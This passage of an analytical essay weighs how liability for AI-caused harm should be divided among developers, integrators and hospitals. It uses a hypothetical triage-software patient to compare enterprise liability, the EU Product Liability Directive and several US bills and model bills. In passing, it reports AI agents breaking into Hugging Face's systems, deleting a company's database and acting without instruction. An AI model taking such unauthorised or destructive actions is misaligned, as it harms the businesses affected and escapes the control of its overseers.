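Suppose the worst disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every disaster, punitive damages of $1 billion per near miss would make developers pay for the whole risk. If there are only ten, the damages for each would have to be $100 billion, ten times what the company and its insurers could pay. Weil accepts that the proposal fails when near misses are rare. A court would also have to estimate how much worse the accident could have been, and two experts could easily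 disagree by a factor of a hundred.

In Chen and Hua's economic model, making companies pay damages above the actual harm for ordinary losses can stop them from giving AI too much autonomy. This can leave society better off even if it reduces research. But when the research is aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability can't produce the ideal result, and regulation can do better.

Weil's rule would probably not help the triage patient. It covers harm that comes from what makes frontier AI so dangerous, and ranking a sick woman too low is a much more ordinary error.

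### From unexplained crashes to every physical injury

Vladeck once ran the consumer protection bureau of the Federal Trade Commission, which uses the common enterprise doctrine against groups of dishonest companies. His essay adapts the doctrine to driverless cars, but only for a small class of accidents. He thinks ordinary product liability can deal with most failures, including unexplained ones that form a pattern. Toyota, for example, received more than 60,000 complaints that its cars accelerated suddenly. Engineers never found a specific defect, but Toyota settled owners' economic-loss claims for $1.3 billion, and a jury awarded $3 million after one crash.

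His proposal is for failures that are rare, inexplicable and not traceable to any defect. Suppose engineers have instructed a car to avoid hitting a person at all costs, even if it has to swerve into a wall, but it brakes gently and hits the pedestrian. Vladeck would make the companies behind the car strictly liable, and gives four reasons:

- The victim did nothing to deserve the loss.
- The companies can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices.
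- Nobody has to pay lawyers and experts to search for a fault that may not exist.
- Companies may innovate more if they can predict what they will owe.

Vladeck would make all the companies that design, program and build the car and its parts jointly and severally liable, even if they share no offices or owners, as long as they worked towards the same end. If the manufacturer alone had to pay, suppliers would have less financial reason to improve their parts. The failure may have started in another company's sensors or software, but under existing law the manufacturer couldn't recover anything from that company without proving a defect. Vladeck admits that his proposal departs substantially from the usual doctrine, which exists to make wrongdoers pay.

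*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (Chan, 2022) extends the idea to medicine by treating the manufacturer, hospital and physician as one strictly liable enterprise. Under the *learned intermediary* doctrine, a manufacturer can often meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who may not understand the AI system any better than they do. Patients can also lose for lack of technical evidence. In *Mracek v. Bryn Mawr Hospital* (2009), a lawsuit over a surgical robot, the court wouldn't let a physician experienced in robotic surgery testify because he lacked technical knowledge of the system, and the manufacturer won without a trial. If the manufacturer, hospital and doctor were one enterprise, a patient wouldn't need to prove which of them had failed.

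Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (2026), goes further and would make manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries that arise from the use of AI, regardless of fault. The proposal depends on three conditions:

1. *The business can avoid the harm most cheaply*, among the parties whose behaviour liability can change.
2. *Liability can't make consumers more careful.* They misjudge risks, and their health and disability insurers charge them the same whatever AI products they use, so they have no financial reason to demand safer ones.
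3. *The remaining risk is insurable*, because injuries strike people separately and an insurer can spread the cost.

Logue rejects enterprise liability for financial advice because it fails the third condition. A market crash hits every client at once, and an AI adviser that had to cover their losses would be insuring a risk it can't control. Logue would instead hold such advisers to a heightened duty of care and a duty of loyalty, with strict liability only for execution errors, such as placing the wrong order.

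For physical injuries, Logue proposes a federal scheme like workers' compensation. Officials would decide claims and award benefits from a fixed schedule, including some compensation for losses such as pain. Injured people couldn't sue under state law for harm the scheme covered.

Limiting the scheme to physical harm is a convenient but rough way to apply the third condition. One faulty model could injure patients at many hospitals at once, a kind of loss that insurers of AI already fear. An AI adviser that misread one client's instructions, however, would cause a purely financial loss that was easy to insure. A legislature could keep the limit for simplicity, but it would need some way to pay for physical injuries to many people at once.

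### What the triage patient would gain

The proposals differ most in what the patient would have to prove.

| Proposal | Who pays her | What she must prove | How the firms settle up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traynor | The integrator, as manufacturer | The product was defective and the defect injured her | The integrator claims against the developer |
| Vladeck | The developer and the integrator | The product failed and injured her, and nobody can trace the failure to a defect | The court must set shares without comparing fault |
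| Chan | The vendors, the hospital and any physician involved | The product injured her | The same, with more parties |
| Logue | The vendors and the hospital, through the scheme | Her injury arose from the use of the product | The statute must say who contributes what |

Vladeck's rule might not help her. He has in mind a machine that acts against its own design, but everyone expects a triage product to be wrong sometimes. If it misses 5% of heart attacks, as its developers expected, her case isn't inexplicable. The product may not be defective either, if no better design was feasible.

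She would do better under Chan's or Logue's proposal, because the error wouldn't have to be a defect or unexplained. It would no longer matter that the integrator cancelled tests, or what its managers believed when they did. She would still have to prove how much harm the delay added, and she would need the log of what the nurse saw. Logue's fixed benefits might come to less than the $500,000 that a court would award her, though she would probably get them sooner.

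Chan expects a common enterprise to give all its members strong incentives to take care. Those incentives depend on how the members divide the damages. Equal shares would again motivate only the hospital, and the members' contracts could again leave the hospital paying most of the loss. Treating the firms as one business makes it much easier for the patient to collect, but unlike a real merger, it doesn't give them shared accounts or a manager who can order the developer to test its model.

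### Objections about fairness and boundaries

When nobody is at fault, some blameless party has to bear the loss. Many people think it is unfair to make someone pay who did nothing wrong, but that objection also applies to choosing to leave the loss with the patient. Compensation, like an insurance payout, doesn't have to imply blame.

A critic of Keating could answer that patients also benefit from the triage product if it shortens their wait, and that health insurance or taxes would spread the cost even more widely. I find this persuasive against the claim that only the firms can fairly pay. It is a weaker argument for leaving the patient uncompensated. A taxpayer-funded compensation scheme would also remove the vendors' financial incentive to prevent further injuries.

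The boundary of the enterprise is harder to defend. The triage product also depends on a cloud provider, a chip manufacturer and the people who labelled the training data. If working "to a common end" is enough to make someone part of the enterprise, as Vladeck suggests, it is hard to say why they should be exempt from liability. A company with a 1% role could then owe the whole $500,000 if the others were bankrupt.

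A better test would include only firms that decide how the product behaves or where people use it. That covers the developer, the integrator and the hospital, and leaves out the chip manufacturer. It should also leave out individual clinicians, whom Chan includes. A physician who followed the hospital's instructions shouldn't be personally liable without fault for a company's software. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download is a borderline case, because it shaped the model's behaviour but doesn't decide where people use it. Any line will be somewhat arbitrary, but firms can buy insurance and write contracts accordingly if they know in advance which side they are on.

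### Objections that depend on the facts

*Firms may withhold useful products.* *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". Weil replies that liability slows a product down only when its expected harm approaches its benefits, which is when society should want caution. But this reply includes only the benefits that developers and their customers receive. A model that helps people who never pay for it could be worth releasing even if its liability exceeds what its customers will pay.

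AEI (2025), a free-market think tank, objects more specifically that special liability for AI will deter people from using it and favour firms with more resources. This is a serious problem in medicine. Suppose that out of 1,000 patients with heart attacks, nurses rank 100 too low when working alone and 50 too low when using the product, and that each mistake costs a patient $500,000. Suppose also that patients can prove negligence in a fifth of the nurses' own mistakes.

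| | Harm to patients | Liability |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses alone, under negligence | $50 million | $10 million |
| Nurses with AI, under enterprise liability | $25 million | $25 million |

The product halves the harm, but liability rises by $15 million. If the hospital bears much of that, through its share or higher prices, it may go back to using nurses alone. A legislature could fix this by applying the same strict rule to triage without AI, which would then cost the hospital $50 million. It could also restrict compensation to patients whom a nurse alone would have ranked correctly, but each patient would then have to prove what a nurse would have done. How serious the problem is for a given product depends on how its error rate compares with that of the people it helps or replaces, which hospitals could measure.

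LawAI, a research institute, argues that deep disagreement about AI's risks makes liability indispensable, though some critics want to wait until people understand AI better. Liability has the advantage that nobody needs to agree on the size of a risk beforehand, because a firm whose product turns out to be as safe as it believed will owe little.

*Users may take less care if someone else pays.* This objection is weak for the triage patient, who could do nothing to make the product safer, and for pedestrians, who have a strong reason to avoid being hit by a car even if they would be compensated. The nurse would not have paid the damages herself under the old rule either. The objection is stronger for a business that gives an AI agent access to its customers' data, because the business can choose what the agent can access. Strict liability could leave such users responsible for their own carelessness.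 How much less careful users would become is unknown and probably varies a lot between products.

One objection to enterprise liability is that a firm may pay for risks it can't reduce. In Tsoy's model, such liability works like a tax and can weaken the incentive to invest in safety. But firms can sometimes prevent errors they can't explain. More testing, for example, can make a model's mistakes rarer even if engineers never learn what causes them. The strength of the objection therefore depends on how much of the harm from a particular product its makers could prevent, and there are no good estimates of that yet. Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defence of negligence liability for developers of general models, partly because negligence is the common law's most flexible cause of action. A negligence rule would meet the objection, but injured people would bear the harm that developers couldn't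 have prevented.

Geistfeld (2026) points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that most victims already have health insurance. If vendors must also insure against those medical bills and pass on the cost in their prices, the public pays for two policies covering the same injury. Even if strict liability makes products safer, people are worse off when the extra insurance costs them more than the added safety is worth.

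Logue also starts from the fact that people have health insurance, but draws the opposite conclusion, because that insurance stops consumers from demanding safer products. A compensation scheme could reduce the duplication by subtracting whatever the patient's health insurer has already paid, but the vendors would then bear less of the harm they cause. If the scheme instead let health insurers reclaim those payments from the vendors, the vendors would bear the full cost, but the insurers would have to spend money pursuing them. The choice depends on how much it costs to move money between insurers and on how many injuries the added liability would prevent, which nobody has measured for AI products.

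## Laws and bills that divide AI liability among firms

Legislators have started writing rules without having those measurements. The European Union's new law on defective products covers software and applies from December 9, 2026. Members of the U.S. Congress have proposed several AI liability bills, but none has become law. California has abolished one defence. These rules divide a loss among developers, integrators and deployers differently, so what the triage patient could recover depends a good deal on where she lives.

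### European vendors answer for defects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. It keeps strict liability for manufacturers and makes clear that software counts as a product, which is still uncertain for a British patient.

Suppose the patient's hospital is in France. The integrator developed the triage product, so it is the manufacturer. The general model is a component, even if it runs on the developer's servers, because a component can be a digital service that the product needs to work. If a defect in the model made the triage product defective, the developer is liable too. When a developer is based outside the EU, its importer or authorised representative in the EU is also liable, so the patient can sue someone within the EU.

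The hospital usually isn't liable under the directive, because it only uses the product. The hospital counts as a manufacturer if it develops the software, puts its own name on it or substantially modifies it. The patient can still sue the hospital for negligence under French law.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The patient doesn't have to prove that a safer design was feasible, as she would in many American courts. Judges must also consider whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" failed to do so, and the triage product's purpose is arguably to keep very sick people from waiting. But nobody expects it to catch every heart attack. She would have a stronger case if she could prove that it misses far more heart attacks in women without chest pain.

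That evidence is in the integrator's files, and the directive helps her get it:

1. She presents enough facts to make her claim plausible.
2. The court orders the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can take steps to protect trade secrets.
3. If the vendor doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the vendor complies but the technology is so complex that she still faces "excessive difficulties", she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.
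5. The vendor can rebut either presumption.

Mobley, who still can't see Workday's bias tests, would have welcomed the third step. But the directive doesn't require anyone to create records, so an integrator that never ran the test, or forbade its testers to write anything down, has nothing to disclose.

However, the integrator's ignorance is a poor defence, because to escape liability it must prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. It could have discovered this one by running the product on old cases.

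### What the vendors can blame on each other

The developer, unlike the integrator, can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the triage product or from the integrator's instructions. For example, the integrator might have told the model to propose level 4 whenever the notes didn't mention chest pain.

If both vendors are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, so the patient can claim full compensation from the other vendor if the integrator is bankrupt. The nurse's mistake doesn't reduce what the vendors owe the patient. They could try to recover part of that amount from the hospital afterwards, under national law.

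No contract can limit a vendor's liability to the patient, but the firms remain largely free to shift the loss among themselves. A large developer can still make the integrator indemnify it. The directive's one special rule about such contracts protects small software suppliers. If a manufacturer has agreed not to seek compensation from one of these suppliers for a defective component, it must keep to that agreement. The rule might protect a start-up that sold the integrator a speech-recognition tool.

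Responsibility can also move to a firm that substantially modifies the product. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk. If the hospital retrains the triage product in this way without permission, it becomes the manufacturer of the modified version, but it isn't liable for defects in parts that its modification didn't affect. If the integrator sold the retraining feature, however, the change is within the integrator's control, and the integrator remains responsible. The same reasoning should apply to an integrator that adapts a model using the developer's own tools.

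### Losses and products the directive leaves out

Only people, not companies, can claim compensation under the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, unless the property or data was only for professional use. PocketOS would recover nothing for its deleted database, and Hugging Face would recover nothing for the break-in. A rejected job applicant couldn't claim under the directive either.

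Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into its own product is still liable for the model's defects, so the patient can claim against that company even though the exemption prevents her from also claiming against the model's makers.

The directive applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. A triage product that the hospital bought in 2025 stays under the 1985 law, at least at first. According to DataGuidance, a product counts as being put on the market again if an update or an AI system's continuous learning substantially modifies it. A big enough update could therefore bring an old product under the new rules.

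Member states must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Until a country does so, a patient there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company. She would have to persuade a court to interpret existing law in her favor, or sue the government for missing the deadline.

### When a hospital becomes a provider

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties and fines, but it doesn't provide compensation. The main duties for making a high-risk system safe fall on its "provider." Under Article 25, a deployer or other firm becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes a system's purpose from one that wasn't high-risk to one that is.

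Emergency patient triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. So if the hospital had no integrator and told nurses to paste their notes into a general chatbot, the hospital could become the provider of a triage system and be responsible for testing and documenting it. The chatbot's original provider would have to supply information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A developer can avoid this duty with one sentence in its documentation, even if it never checks what its customers do.

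These duties don't apply yet. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the EU has delayed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The delay also affects compensation. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. For now, the patient can't rely on the Act's high-risk rules to trigger that presumption, though rules on medical devices might help her. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that disclosure duties can deal with responsibility split among several firms, and they think AI agents widen the gaps in what each firm knows.

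### A withdrawn directive and a phone charger

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament argued about the withdrawal on October 22, 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called it "a big mistake" and wanted the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI. Van Sparrentak said that if a phone charger explodes, people call it dangerous junk and hold the manufacturer liable. The centre-right's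 Arba Kokalari, who had led Parliament's work on trimming the AI Act, replied that the Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, considers the Act sufficient for autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). However, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, whom Jahangir interviewed, names the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

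Kokalari's answer is weak, because a fine under the AI Act doesn't compensate the victim. But van Sparrentak's comparison is also slightly inaccurate, because from December 9 a faulty triage product that injures a patient is in much the same legal position as a faulty charger. The clearest gap is in losses to businesses, which include most of the damage AI agents have done so far. For example, a company whose systems a test agent breaks into is not a consumer with a defective product.

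Bringing back the 2022 text would only partly fill that gap, because a company would still have to prove fault. It would help the triage patient even less, because a nurse confirmed her triage level, and the text's recitals (the explanatory notes at the start) excluded cases in which the AI only gave advice and a human made the decision.

### A hospital that may leave the lawsuit

The American bill closest to the European directive is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced on September 29, 2025. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers in federal court. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified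 the system or intentionally misused it.

Otherwise, the deployer can ask the court to dismiss it from the lawsuit if the developer is available, solvent and within the court's jurisdiction, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Many American states already let a blameless retailer leave a product liability case this way. The integrator would presumably count as the developer of the triage product, so the hospital could leave the case if the integrator could pay, unless the hospital was independently at fault.

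This gives the hospital a reason to check a vendor's finances before buying. But a vendor can become insolvent during a lawsuit. An integrator with $1 million looks solvent when the first patient claims $500,000, so the hospital leaves the lawsuit. If nineteen more patients then sue, the integrator may be bankrupt before the first patient collects.

The patient would also have to prove more than in France. For a defective design, she needs to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, though she can rely on circumstantial evidence when such harm ordinarily comes from a defect. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists another ground, an unreasonably dangerous defect that was present at deployment. An integrator might answer that a later update introduced the fault. The European directive rules out that defense for software within the manufacturer's control.

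The National Law Review article questions whether it is fair to apply the bill to harm that happens before it becomes law, and reports complaints that its standards are too vague. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed lapses when the current session ends on January 3, 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Reckless design, or only careless?

Hawley has also introduced a narrower bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is hard to apply when no human intended the break-in.

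Hawley planned to hold AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill appears to be stricter on developers than that. According to a Taiwanese summary, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), an operator's liability would depend on knowledge and recklessness, while a developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. "Reasonable" and "should have known" are the usual language of negligence, which is a low threshold for a crime, especially one for which Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

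Separate tests for the two firms make sense, because the operator chooses the agent's task and the developer builds its safeguards. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the triage patient.

The patient might gain more from the CLAIM Act, a draft bill that Representative Lori Trahan released in October 2026. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) adds that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue, and the patient is a third party to all the firms' contracts. However, the draft concerns harm by AI *agents*, and a product that proposes a number for a nurse to confirm may not be one. Her claim would be stronger if the hospital let the product assign patients to the queue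 without a nurse's confirmation.

### California abolishes one excuse

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A Canadian tribunal thought Air Canada was making that argument about its chatbot.

AB 316 doesn't create a new claim, and defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or blame someone else. In the triage case, nobody needs to argue that the software acted alone, because the integrator can still blame the nurse, and the hospital can still blame the integrator. The law may matter more in California's lawsuit against OpenAI, whose agents did things that nobody had told them to do.

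### One model bill that includes everyone

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published two model bills in July 2026, which are templates for legislators and have no legal force. The two bills take nearly opposite approaches to dividing a loss.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a bill for American states, makes the developer of a "frontier" model its manufacturer. A frontier model has broad abilities and could cause death or serious injury if it ran without meaningful human control. If the model is defective, every developer, distributor and deployer whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm is jointly and severally liable. A model built and used for a single task is exempt, but the triage product runs on a general model, so the bill would probably cover it. Both the integrator and the hospital meet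 the bill's definition of a deployer.

The patient would still have to prove a defect. The bill lists factors for courts to consider, including whether the developer tested the model in high-risk fields where people would foreseeably use it, and whether people could realistically override the model. An override that is impractical in real working conditions doesn't by itself protect the developer from liability, which would help a patient whose nurse had four minutes to decide.

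The bill voids any contract that makes another firm indemnify a frontier developer. In the earlier example, the patient collected $500,000 from the hospital, the integrator's contract capped its debt to the hospital at $60,000, and the integrator had indemnified the developer. With the same shares of responsibility, the final payments would change as follows:

| Party | All contract terms enforced | Indemnity void | Indemnity and cap void |
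|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Integrator | $160,000 | $60,000 | $250,000 |
| Hospital | $340,000 | $340,000 | $150,000 |

Voiding only the indemnity would help the integrator but not the hospital. It is unclear whether the cap would survive. The bill also voids contract terms that "waive, limit, or predetermine the forum or governing law" for claims under it. A court could read "limit" as covering the cap, or could read the whole clause as covering only where people sue and under which law. A legislator who wanted to protect hospitals should resolve this in the bill's text.

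*Alteration.* A developer isn't the manufacturer if someone else substantially altered the model and the alteration caused the harm. The developer has to prove both. Routine fine-tuning, writing prompts and connecting the model to a database don't count, and neither does any change the developer should have known that releasing the model would make possible. So the developer couldn't escape liability by showing that the integrator had adapted the model to triage notes. The European test is less generous to the patient because it depends on whether the manufacturer consented to the change.

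The common-control clause extends the definition of a developer to companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share an owner with it, if they have day-to-day authority over building, testing or releasing AI models. A parent company that runs its subsidiary's launches can't use an underfunded subsidiary to avoid liability. Passive investors are exempt. Like the rule in *Bestfoods*, the clause gives a parent an incentive to stay out of its subsidiary's operations. It also covers only developers, so a large vendor could still put the triage product itself in a subsidiary with $1 million.

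*Records.* Developers must keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after a model's release. If a developer can't produce them, the court may presume that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. But the most useful record in the triage case is the integrator's test on women without chest pain, and the duty doesn't cover integrators that only build on someone else's model. Extending it to them, at least for high-risk products, would be an easy improvement.

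### Another that exempts the deployers

The second model bill, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), places strict liability on frontier developers alone. Victims wouldn't have to prove a defect. Integrators, deployers, distributors and users are exempt, and contracts can't make them indemnify the developer. The bill applies only if a model causes one of the following, in a single event or over any 12 months:

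- at least 100 deaths;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after the release, including those involving modified versions.

One missed heart attack is far below these thresholds. But if a fault in the developer's model seriously injured twenty patients at each of 25 hospitals within a year, the total would reach the threshold of 500, and the developer would owe all of them compensation without proof of a defect. With 499 such patients, it would owe nothing under this bill, so their lawyers would have good reason to look for another injured patient. Otherwise, each patient would need some other claim.

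The bill channels liability, but less strictly than nuclear law does. It leaves negligence and product liability law in place, so a patient could still sue an integrator that had skipped its tests. The exempt firms therefore keep some reason to be careful and to pass on warnings, and the exemption protects a hospital less than it seems to.

The two bills could operate together. The first suits ordinary injuries, where several firms could have helped prevent the harm and a court has time to determine their shares. The second suits catastrophes, where most deployers would go bankrupt long before they had paid their share, and arguing over shares would mainly delay compensation to victims.

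### Does existing law already do the job?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits under existing law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules.

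There is a serious case for relying on existing law instead of new legislation. Courts have applied negligence law to many new technologies without waiting for a legislature, and judges can consider the facts of accidents that no legislator foresaw. Even the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm, who wants Congress to adopt strict liability for developers, told senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" for new situations. Ohm thinks state negligence law and the Federal Trade Commission's rules against unfair practices could both apply to AI agents, according to Roll Call. Many Republicans also fear that new rules would help China catch up.

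The critics answer that existing law has gaps, the largest of them in criminal law. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), Ohm says that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face break-in, they would read like an indictment with a confession. Yet Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't look to a charge under the current hacking law. The law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted by Stanciuc, warns that an agent could commit what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable". The privacy lawyer Elimu Kajunju is more hopeful about current law, and argues that only the first company whose agents broke into something could plead ignorance, because after several incidents everyone knows that it can happen. That is a good argument that later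 companies would know the risk, but it doesn't establish the intention that the hacking law requires.

The administration's position on civil claims depends on what Bessent meant. Taken literally, his sentence is closer to Trahan's draft than to current law, because negligence law doesn't make creators liable for everything they build. It also doesn't specify which firm is the creator when one company trains the model and another builds the product. A threat of lawsuits won't worry a developer that expects to get out of the case early.

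State laws might close some of the gaps, but Congress could override them. A Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Those laws could include AB 316 and any state version of the first model bill. An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would have overridden some state rules while letting states adopt stronger protections (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). If Congress adopts a duty of care and overrides stricter state laws, patients across the country would have to prove carelessness by firms that hold most of the evidence.

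### The rules side by side

| Rule and status | Who pays first | What the victim must prove | Can contracts shift the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (applies from December 9, 2026) | The integrator, or the developer if its model was defective | A defect, damage and causation, with presumptions to help | Between firms, yes; against the victim, no |
| AI LEAD Act (introduced, not law) | The developer of the product; the deployer may have to stay in the case if the developer can't pay | A defect and causation | Probably between firms; the bill bars user terms that unreasonably limit liability |
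| Hawley-Murphy bill (introduced, not law) | The agent's operator or developer | Hacking damage, plus a reckless operator or a developer without reasonable safeguards | Civil damages probably; criminal punishment no |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | The developer | That the AI caused the harm, but not carelessness | Probably between firms, unless the final text forbids it |
| California's AB 316 (in force) | Whoever is liable under other law | Whatever the other law requires | Yes, between firms |
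| First model bill (template) | Any firm in the chain whose conduct was a proximate cause | A defect in the model and causation | Not by indemnifying the developer; caps are unclear |
| Second model bill (template) | The frontier developer | Catastrophic harm and causation | No |
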